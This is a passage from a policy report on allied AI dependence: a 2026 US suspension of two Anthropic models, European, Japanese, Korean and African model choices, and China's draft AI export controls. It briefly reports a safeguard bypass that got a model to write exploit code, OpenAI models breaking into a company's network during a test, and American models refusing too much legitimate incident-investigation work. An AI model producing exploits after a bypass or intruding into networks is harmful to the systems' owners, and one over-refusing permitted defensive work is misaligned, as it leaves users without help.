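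Membership could predict purchases better if Washington tied chip licences to it. The closest precedent is the July 2026 rule for the Emirates, a Pax Silica member, but G42's concessions contributed more to that rule than membership did. Kazakhstan has made no comparable public commitments for its data-centre valley.

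## Europe, Japan and South Korea after the June 2026 suspension of Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred citizens of Japan, South Korea and Britain from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although the three countries had joined Pax Silica exactly six months earlier. The order made no exception for allies. It lasted eighteen days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers lost little. But allied governments had seen Washington withdraw a closed model overnight and had to decide how much to spend on protection against a longer interruption.

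### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model to defend software. Herald Business reported that Anthropic had added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to the programme on 2 June, including Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency. The same day, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions were also joining, under an understanding with the US Treasury (*Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026).

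Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. When officials learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

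The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) told customers that all its other models would stay available. Some companies could still have lost a service without having chosen Fable 5, because some software automatically adopts the newest model, a risk the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned about in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

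Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the order was necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the bypass gave a foreign spy agency little it could not already get. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" to cooperate.

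How allies should respond to the June order depends on the reason for it. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. If they were right, an ally could protect itself by also buying from another American company. But on 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. That suggests a wider policy, and buying from a second American company would not protect an ally from it.

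#### A new use of export controls

The Commerce Department combined two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence because of the risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) considers it new to treat access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely over a cloud service is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access.

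An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). In August five senators were still asking which legal powers the administration would use next time. Allied customers therefore do not know whether American law allows another such order.

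#### Partial release, then full release

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations regained access. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Japanese and South Korean institutions that had joined Glasswing three weeks earlier had to wait for access.

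The department ended the controls on 30 June, so access to Fable 5 no longer needed a licence, and the model returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the US government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards for testing. On 30 June it was still working with Washington on restoring Mythos 5, the stronger model, to foreign partners, so allied defenders still needed American cooperation to get it.

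### What allied governments said

European politicians reacted quickly. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. The model had been public for only three days, so any pilot must have been at a very early stage.

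Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Moving some of the company's servers to Europe would not have helped in June, because the order applied to users' nationality, not server location. Anthropic would have had to move its models and its legal control out of the United States, and sending the models abroad now required a licence.

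The G7 summit in Evian, France, began days after the order. Diplomats told Reuters that leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). The leaders adopted nine joint statements, none on access to advanced models. Macron instead announced plans for a group of democracies to set common standards and share information about security (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026)). Ministers were to finish the plans in September. Such a group might give allies earlier warning of the next restriction, but Macron did not describe any promise of continued access.

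On 16 June Katayama said that the three-day public release of the models might itself have increased the risks to Japanese banks, and that Washington had not yet given a precise official explanation. The minister wanted the United States to give Japan "most-favored" treatment in what it disclosed, and wanted to speed up testing already under way with a second, unnamed company.

South Korea's science ministry discussed countermeasures on 15 June, after the country's security agency and three of its largest companies lost access to Mythos. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* concluded that the order had disrupted Korean responses to cyber threats. Herald Business reports that the organisations had received login credentials but had not yet started using the model. On that account, South Korea lost a planned defence. The Koreans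 who wanted a national alternative also wanted Claude back. Two days after the ministry's meeting, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum on AI safety with the same ministry.

### What they paid for

Allied governments had started most of their AI programmes before June. The European Commission announced its plan for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, in February 2025, and proposed new criteria for public purchases of cloud and AI services on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order. South Korea was already financing national models, and Japan had published a strategy for AI robots in March. The suspension strengthened the case for these programmes, but there is little sign so far that it increased their public funding.

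#### The European Union's tender

On 30 July the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers, invited companies to bid to build as many as seven AI gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips.

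The EU and national governments will commit to buying computing time from the gigafactories rather than owning them, and the guaranteed income should make it easier for the builders to raise money. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) puts public support at up to €10 billion and expects another €20 billion from private investors. Open Future finds that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. National governments should match that sum, and the rest depends on an EU budget that member states have not yet agreed. In early 2025 the EU had spoken of €20 billion for gigafactories.

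Bids to build AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. One part of the tender closed on 3 December, and the other will stay open until 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Nearly six months after politicians called the suspension a wake-up call, some governments had yet to commit their share of the funding. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gave a plan to choose the winners in early 2027 and start operations within 18 months, so Europe is unlikely to have a working gigafactory before mid-2028.

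#### Mistral

Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, has moved faster. Seven banks lent it $830 million for 13,800 Nvidia chips at a data centre near Paris, according to Linklaters, which advised the banks. Nvidia reports that an earlier Mistral installation is running and that Mistral aims for 200 megawatts of computing capacity across Europe by 2027. Mistral also plans a 1.4-gigawatt campus with Nvidia, the French public investment bank and MGX, an investor backed by the Emirati state.

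Mistral attracted private money after the suspension. In August ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, CMA CGM and the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts bought several years of computing capacity that Mistral had yet to build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). In September Mistral raised €3 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). Mistral calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company, though it equals about half a percent of what Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. The timing suggests that fear of another cut-off helped Mistral, but its customers may simply have wanted scarce computing power.

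Nvidia supplies all the chips in these deals. Brookings adds that Mistral increasingly depends on Microsoft for financing and customers. Mistral can run its existing models without American permission, but it cannot expand at this pace without American chips.

#### Japan's Noetra

Noetra is a private company with 44 investors, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. Japan's economy ministry and its technology agency commissioned it to develop models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The ministry's programme will spend ¥1 trillion (roughly $6 billion to $7 billion), including ¥387.3 billion in the first year, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). Unlike most of the EU's money, the first year's funding does not depend on a budget that governments still have to negotiate.

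Noetra plans a computing centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, a little over a third of the number in one of the EU's smaller gigafactories. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Until then Noetra will train its models on computers run by Japanese providers. It aims to have a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030.

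NVIDIA will supply the processors, racks, networking and much of the software (NVIDIA, 2026). IDC calls the arrangement sovereignty "built on dependence". Noetra will share its trained weights with Japanese companies, which could keep using them if Washington later stopped chip deliveries. Export controls before 2028 would do more damage, because the centre would not yet have its chips.

#### South Korea's national models

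South Korea makes domestic groups compete for public support to build national models. The science ministry reports that the research group Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. In 2025 the ministry counted 59 American notable models, 35 Chinese and eight Korean. These counts do not measure quality, and Brookings judges that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese systems. But South Korea already has its own models, while the EU and Noetra must wait until 2028 for their planned computing centres.

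### Modular sovereignty

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty" as a response to this dependence. A country would keep control and a choice of suppliers at the layers of the AI stack that matter most to it, and accept dependence at the others. Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool whatever requires scale, such as large training runs, computing centres, testing and energy investment. Each would then build its own applications on the shared base and decide how to use them.

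The Brookings proposal concentrates on industrial and physical AI because American platforms are less established there. China is already strong in robotics, so the proposal would avoid competing on price and focus on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls the system. Public purchasing would provide the demand. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, 200 times the public money on offer for gigafactories.

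Brookings uses two European projects to show how a middle-power AI project could succeed or fail. Airbus had its own balance sheet, one organisation responsible for delivery, and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a plan for a shared European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. A middle-power AI project would need to be more like Airbus.

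Money is the largest obstacle. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the likely European and national sources can supply tens of billions. Trade rules also limit how far governments can favour one another's companies. Washington might also object. The State Department's draft letter telling partners to choose sides warned against "duplicative initiatives", which Brookings notes could cover a purely European and Japanese project with no link to China.

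### Would it have helped in June?

The June suspension is a test of modular sovereignty. The last column of this table is an inference about a broader American cut-off that would also cover older models, cloud services and chips.

| Layer | June 2026 | A broader cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 failed; older models kept working | Would fail |
| American cloud services | Kept working | Could fail, because the provider runs the machines |
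| Chips in allied data centres | Kept working | Would keep working, but replacements and additions could stop |
| Open-weight models on a buyer's own machines | Kept working | Would keep working |
| Applications | Failed if they could use only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Would fail unless they could switch to a model that still worked |

The Brookings plan for modular sovereignty would not have preserved access to Mythos 5. It does not aim to match the best American models, and no allied model could have replaced Mythos 5. Its emphasis on robots and factories would not have helped either, because the Japanese and South Korean institutions in Glasswing wanted Mythos to defend their networks.

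Brookings wants customers to be able to move their data and applications between suppliers, a much cheaper part of the plan that would have helped in June. An application that could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, a GPT model or a Mistral model would have lost some quality but kept running. The customer may need to test the second model and check its contracts and data rules in advance, but a company could do that in months, without waiting for a gigafactory.

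The new computing centres would matter more in a broader cut-off. In June, customers of Fable 5 could fall back on other models that American companies were still running in their own data centres. If those models had also been cut off, hospitals and banks would have needed enough local chips to run a replacement for everyone at once. Europe and Japan will still be buying those chips from Nvidia, so the centres will protect them only if the chips arrive before a dispute starts. Brookings suggests that governments buy and store advanced chips jointly. This would help in a dispute of a year or two, but stored chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear.

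Allies could also withhold goods that the American AI industry needs, namely Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory chips. Brookings advises against threatening to do so, because that would invite the confrontation the strategy is meant to avoid. Still, an American official considering a broad cut-off of allies would have to take this possibility into account, which makes a narrow order like the one in June more likely than a broad one.

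### Chinese models as a fallback

A downloaded Chinese model may be the cheapest protection against an American cut-off. Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models in reserve in case closed ones become unavailable, and would accept Chinese models where users can adapt them securely. Five Democratic U.S. senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that unpredictable restrictions would push companies and governments, in the United States and abroad, towards Chinese models. One of their examples is the share price of a blacklisted Chinese AI company, which roughly doubled after the June order, though this reflects investors' expectations rather than actual sales.

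The second example is stronger. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's network during a test. The company used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because safeguards made American models refuse too much of the work. The obstacle was refusals rather than an export control, but running a model on its own machines solved the problem.

Several allied governments limit this option. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. The next month, Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems, and South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. The Italian and South Korean measures applied to DeepSeek's online service but not to downloaded copies of its models. Australia's rule probably also prevents federal agencies from running DeepSeek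 models on their own machines. But it does not bind private businesses, and it covers only DeepSeek, so it does not by itself rule out Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi.

Under these rules, a security ministry faces a harder choice than a retailer does. A retailer can keep a Chinese model in reserve for product descriptions and translations at almost no cost. A ministry that distrusts Chinese software in its defences would need a Mistral, Korean or American open-weight model, and may have to accept weaker performance. Access to Chinese models is not guaranteed either. Lee Jinwon, chief technology officer of the Korean chip company HyperAccel, told Asia Business Daily that some already restrict foreign use. A buyer that wants a Chinese fallback therefore has to download and test it while it is still available.

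## African developers and Chinese open-weight models

Developers in much of Africa already build on Chinese models, usually without any ministry taking part in the choice, while European and East Asian governments discuss these models as a fallback. A Ugandan engineer who wants a model that understands Luganda can download Alibaba's Qwen without signing a contract or applying for a licence. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Munga (2026) reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models. Munga warns against concluding that these developers have chosen China, because they are choosing products that suit them and could switch to better ones.

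### Uganda's Sunflower

In 2025 Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built two Sunflower models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, on the Chinese model Qwen 3. It trained Qwen 3 further on text in Ugandan languages, then on examples of requests and good answers. *Sunflower* (2025), the paper describing the work, reports state-of-the-art translation accuracy for 24 of the 31 languages spoken in Uganda.

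Translation is a convenient test because a model cannot translate a sentence well without understanding it, and many Ugandans need translations anyway. But a good translation score does not show that the model gives sound advice about a sick child or a diseased crop. The developers acknowledge that Sunflower still makes things up and is less well tuned for other tasks. They had encouraging early results when they gave the model web search results to use in its answers. Volunteers who speak several Ugandan languages also tested it in person.

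*Sunflower* argues that the same steps could work in any country, even one with many languages. Its developers want local communities to make a series of smaller models, rather than one giant model to cover every language. That plan needs someone to publish a strong base model, since few groups of this size could afford to train a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION team gave up training from scratch for the same reason.

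A local group also has to run the model it builds, which takes memory roughly equal to the number of parameters times the size of each one. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the larger Sunflower needs 64 gigabytes and the smaller one 28. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts these figures to 16 and 7 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Either model then fits on a good laptop, but even the smaller one is too big for most phones.

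### The turn to Gemma

Sunbird used Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, for newer work. Munga says Sunbird chose it because Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3, need less computing power to run, can be embedded in phones, and can be trained on speech as well as text.

The first two reasons belong together. A developer pays for training once and for running the model every time someone uses it, so the total cost is

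total cost = T + N × r

where T is the cost of training, N the number of requests and r the cost of answering one. If T is the same for two models, the one with the lower r is cheaper however many people use it, and the gap widens as the service grows. On a phone, the developer's r falls almost to zero because the user's own device does the work. A model with 4 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 2 gigabytes of memory. It can also keep working where there is no signal.

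Speech matters because many of the people Sunbird wants to reach read little or not at all. A text-only model can answer a spoken question only after a separate program transcribes it, and any transcription errors carry over into the model's input. A model trained on both speech and text can process the recording directly.

Alibaba also publishes small Qwen models, so size alone probably does not explain the switch. The combination of speech, small size and low running cost is a better explanation, though it comes from one developer's experience. The switch supports Munga's view that these choices are practical. It did not require a change in Ugandan foreign policy, and Sunbird's Sunflower still runs on Qwen.

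Munga also argues that more developers would choose American models if American companies offered competitive ones. Sunbird's case fits this argument, but it also shows that a competitive American model already exists. Google's open-weight Gemma models are available to every African developer, yet Qwen remains far ahead of them in the best-known count of adoption. Either Gemma suits only some of the work, or developers have habits, tools and examples built around Qwen that discourage them from switching.

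### Kenya and Nigeria

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, runs a free text-message service that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers. In 2023 it released UlizaLlama, a Swahili model built on Meta's Llama 2. Llama was then the obvious open-weight base. Qwen later became popular among developers of African-language models partly because its strong multilingual models arrived as Llama's lead was shrinking.

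Nigeria's government took part in choosing a national model. In September 2025 the communications ministry and Awarri, a Lagos company, released N-ATLaS, which handles Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. They built it on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The ministry could present the model as Nigerian because Nigerians had collected the language data and could keep the finished weights, regardless of who made the base model.

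Developers in Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda all started from someone else's open-weight model and added local languages. The Kenyan and Nigerian developers used American models, while the Ugandan developers used a Chinese model first and then an American one. Three projects are too few to show how common each choice is across Africa's 54 countries, so adoption figures are needed.

### Four ways to count adoption

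Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models. Munga cites its figures from summer 2026, which show more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen and 83,000 of Google's models, the second-largest family. A derivative is a model that someone has made from another, for example by further training or compression, and uploaded with the original named as its base. Qwen's lead of about 1.8 to 1 is a good sign of what developers worldwide like to build on, but the figures do not separate derivatives by country or measure how many people use them.

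The count of derivatives measures how many adapted models people upload, not how much those models are used. A chain of clinics in Kampala could download Qwen once, adapt it privately and answer questions from 50,000 patients without adding to the count, while a hobbyist who uploads ten compressed copies of the same model would add ten, even if nobody ever ran them.

Download counts have a similar problem. An automated system may fetch the same model every time a server restarts, so a single company can generate thousands of downloads. Counts can also understate use, because a university can download a model once and share it with all its students by memory stick.

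OpenRouter, an American marketplace that sends customers' requests to hundreds of models, can measure traffic directly. Its study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025 found that Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13 percent of its tokens on average over the preceding year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. These figures measure the amount of text processed rather than the number of users, and a programming agent can process a million tokens in an afternoon, as many as 2,000 short health questions of 500 tokens each. Customers billed in Africa accounted for less than 1 percent of OpenRouter's business, so its rankings mostly reflect programmers in North America, Asia and Europe.

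Microsoft's diffusion reports come closer to counting people. They estimate the share of each country's working-age population that uses generative AI from Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The report on the second half of 2025 estimated that use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft sells competing services, and estimates based on computers are weakest where most people go online by phone. The finding also concerns a different kind of use from Sunflower, because most people use DeepSeek through its app or website, not a downloaded copy.

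| Measure | Figure | What can inflate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | Over 150,000 for Qwen, 83,000 for Google (2026) | One person uploading many versions | Models that organisations adapt and keep private |
| Downloads | Varies with the period and the site | Automated and repeated downloads | Copies passed from one user to another |
| Traffic on OpenRouter | About 13% for Chinese open-weight models (year to late 2025) | Long tasks that use many tokens | Models on users' own machines; customers who buy directly from the developer |
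| Microsoft's estimates of users | DeepSeek use in Africa two to four times that of other regions (late 2025) | Occasional users counting like daily ones | Local models working behind another service |

The clinics in Kampala would barely show up in any of the four rows. A mother who asks them a question may never learn that a model answered it, or that the model was Chinese. Better evidence would come from asking a sample of African hospitals, banks and software firms which models they run, and on whose machines.

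### Chinese finance and model choice

China also finances AI projects abroad, which might influence these choices. AidData counts at least 77 countries with such projects, and the true number may be higher because lenders do not publish every contract. The count covers far more than language models, since a loan for a data centre or a camera network can enable AI without specifying a model.

Finance could influence model choice through the infrastructure it pays for. If a Chinese loan funds a data centre and a Chinese company trains its staff, the easiest model to run there may be one that the company has already set up. Microsoft partly attributes DeepSeek's popularity in Africa to promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei, which would be a commercial version of the same effect.

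A developer does not need a Chinese loan to download Qwen, and a government that accepts Chinese money can still build on an American model. Nigeria, one of the largest recipients of Chinese finance, built its national model on Llama. One exception cannot disprove a general pattern, but it shows that Chinese finance did not determine Nigeria's choice, even though the government itself sponsored the model.

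A proper test would compare similar projects in countries that received a lot of Chinese finance and countries that received little, and record which base model each project uses. It would also have to control for income, because poorer countries borrow more from China and have more reason to want free models. Borrowing from China and using Chinese models would therefore be correlated even if the loans had no effect.

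### Beijing considers limits

African developers who build on Chinese models depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish them. That became less certain in July 2026. China's commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, some of them not yet released. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) summarises the Reuters report of the talks. They covered limits on both closed and open models, and whether to treat leaks or theft of the technology as a national security offence.

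Later that month President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. His next point, as Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Some observers concluded that Beijing had decided in favour of open release. But Chinese law regularly pairs development with security, and Webster judged in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

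Meta's deal to buy the start-up Manus for more than $2 billion had also alarmed Chinese regulators. Manus developed its AI agent in China but moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, before agreeing to the sale. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, argues that the case pushed the government towards formal rules on AI exports.

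### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

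The draft would restrict a large model, meaning that its export would need a licence, if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world
- its developer trained it on what Chinese law calls "important data" and uses it to provide services

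The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a stricter legal category. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, says the data rules apply to models of any size.

Rong counts three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but would qualify because it ranks in the top ten. The draft would not affect it, however, because DeepSeek has already published its weights.

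Everything Sunbird uses is far below the size limit of two trillion parameters, which is more than 60 times the size of the larger Sunflower. Training computation is commonly estimated as about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so a 32-billion-parameter version would have taken roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of the training limit. A small Qwen model would be restricted only if Alibaba had trained it on important data.

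African developers could still feel the effect indirectly. Companies often train their small models on the answers of their largest ones, a method called distillation. Alibaba could keep doing this inside China. Outside developers who want to distil a large Chinese model would need either its weights or access to an online service whose terms the company can change.

#### Online access and open releases

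The ministry's controls would apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. An online service does not count as a transfer because the model stays on the developer's servers and only the answers cross the border. A ministry spokesperson said the controls would not cover forms of access such as apps, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model.

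| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| App, website, API or online software | Not covered |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Weights that the developer has already published | Not covered |
| New open release of a restricted model | Licence, almost automatic |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, can be automatic |
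| Unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's machines | Licence, with no general shortcut |
| Model trained on core data | Banned |

The spokesperson said that companies publishing open-source technology could in effect export as soon as they file. The proposal therefore does not close off open-weight models, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that Chinese developers could keep expanding abroad. Today, releasing a model above the thresholds is a commercial decision. Under the draft, a new release would need a licence, which the government would grant automatically for now. Judging from how licensing works, officials could later slow or refuse licences without a new law, though the ministry has announced no plan to refuse anyone.

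The American order of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using two closed models online but did not affect downloaded models. China's draft would cover the transfer of weights, which Sunflower depends on, but not online use. An African company that wants to protect itself from both governments therefore needs copies of the weights, and gains little from holding one American and one Chinese subscription.

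The ministry also promises easier terms for members of WAICO when they need technology for training, sharing or making rules. Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa are members. Permission for open releases is already close to automatic for everyone, so the promise would matter most for unpublished models. A member government that asked a Chinese company to install its strongest model in a national data centre might get permission faster than a non-member would. The ministry has not said how much faster or on what conditions.

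#### The first registrations

Part of the announcement took effect at once, and since 16 October Chinese companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, including exports already under way. The rule covers transfers of ownership, licences to use Chinese technology abroad and foreign purchases of Chinese technology owners. Companies must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value. The ministry will have this information before its rules are final.

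Six days later Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then published their models and licensed them for use abroad. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about the post. Because the account is linked to state media, its post is better evidence of what Beijing wants companies to believe than of how the process went.

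If the report is right, registration did not delay two of the developers that matter most to users abroad. Their experience does not show what a licence would involve, because registering only requires a company to give the ministry information. Both companies are also well known, so their quick registrations are a poor guide for a smaller developer that cannot tell whether its model is in the top ten. The ministry leaves companies to judge for themselves whether a technology falls under the rule. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that businesses were now waiting for clearer operating guidance.

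The comment period ended on 15 November. By early December there was no sign of a final catalogue, so the thresholds remained proposals and the registration rule stayed in force.

### Weights already downloaded

Announcement No. 48 does not affect Chinese models that African developers have already downloaded. The ministry's text excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Even without that exclusion, Beijing could not recall the files, because developers lose control of model weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

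The exclusion for a published model does not extend to its successors. If Alibaba published a new model above the thresholds, it would have to use the licensing route, even if earlier versions were already free. Help from the developer could also fall under the rules. An African partnership like Alibaba's with AI Singapore might need registration if Alibaba shared unpublished techniques on the list.

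An interruption in the supply of new models would hurt developers more the faster their base model goes out of date. Sunflower could keep translating for years with its current weights, because Ugandan languages change slowly. A team that uses Chinese models to write software or look for security flaws would fall behind within months.

Sunbird's move to Gemma is the best available evidence of what switching involves. The engineers had to pay for training again, but they could reuse what they had learned and much of the Ugandan text they had gathered. Local text and recordings are harder for a small organisation to replace than a base model, because several companies publish base models and hardly anyone else collects data in most of Uganda's languages.

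## What the cases have in common, and a forecast

Five factors recur in these cases: the buyer's security dependence on the United States, its installed base, price, fear that a supplier or its government will cut off access, and how easily the buyer can reverse the purchase. The last varies widely. Sunbird moved from a Chinese base model to an American one by paying for another round of training, while Germany has argued about its Huawei base stations for eight years and Finland still runs the Soviet reactors it agreed to buy in 1969.

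The table rates each factor for twelve decisions. The ratings are inferences from the cases, not published scores. "Decisive" marks the factor that seems to explain the outcome best.

| Buyer and purchase | Security dependence on the US | Installed base | Weight of price | Fear of being cut off | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, American supercomputer | Low | None | Low | High | Moderate |
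| Finland, Soviet reactors | Low | None | Low | Moderate | Very low |
| Japan, 5G without Huawei | High, decisive | Small | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Britain, Huawei ban | High, decisive | Large | Moderate | High | Low |
| Germany, Huawei kept | High | Very large, decisive | High | Low | Low |
| Emirates, chips for G42 | High | Small | Low | High, decisive | Low |
| Saudi Arabia, Arabic model | High | None | Unclear | Low | High, decisive |
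| Malaysia, Nvidia over Huawei chips | Low | Large | Low | High, decisive | Low |
| Singapore, SEA-LION on Qwen | Moderate | Small | Moderate | Low | High |
| Kazakhstan, data-centre valley | Low | Small | Unclear | High | Low |
| Europe, Japan and South Korea, own models and computing centres | High | Large | Low | High, decisive | Low |
| Uganda, Sunflower models | Low | Small | High, decisive | Low | High |

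The table lists no decisive factor for four of the cases. India took the machine that Washington was willing to sell, and Finland depended on good relations with Moscow, not Washington. Singapore chose Qwen mainly because it handled more languages, but the table has no column for quality. Kazakhstan has not received its chips yet, so it is not clear whether its double membership works.

### Which factor fits which layer

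Fear of being cut off best fits how countries choose chips. Buyers that need advanced chips in quantity want American ones, whether or not they rely on Washington for defence. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei tried to place small numbers of its Ascend chips in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but the efforts came to little under the threat of American backlash. Malaysia has much weaker military ties to Washington than the other three, but the outcome was the same. Security ties matter more for the terms of access than for the choice of supplier, as the Emirates' easier licensing shows. Kazakhstan fits this explanation worst, because it joined WAICO while planning a project that needs American chips.

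For networks and cloud services, security ties help explain which governments wanted Huawei out, and the installed base explains how long removal took. The Gulf states are an exception, since they depended on American protection and kept Huawei anyway. There is less evidence for the AI cloud, because Chinese providers have barely competed for customers outside China, and American companies already hold most of the installed base.

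No single factor best explains which models governments use. Fear of a cut-off pushes ministries towards models they can run themselves, and so does the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House finds that even American allies are increasingly worried about the law. Security ties with the United States also affect whether a Chinese model is an acceptable alternative. Saudi Arabia is the exception, an American security partner that commissioned its Arabic model from a Chinese company.

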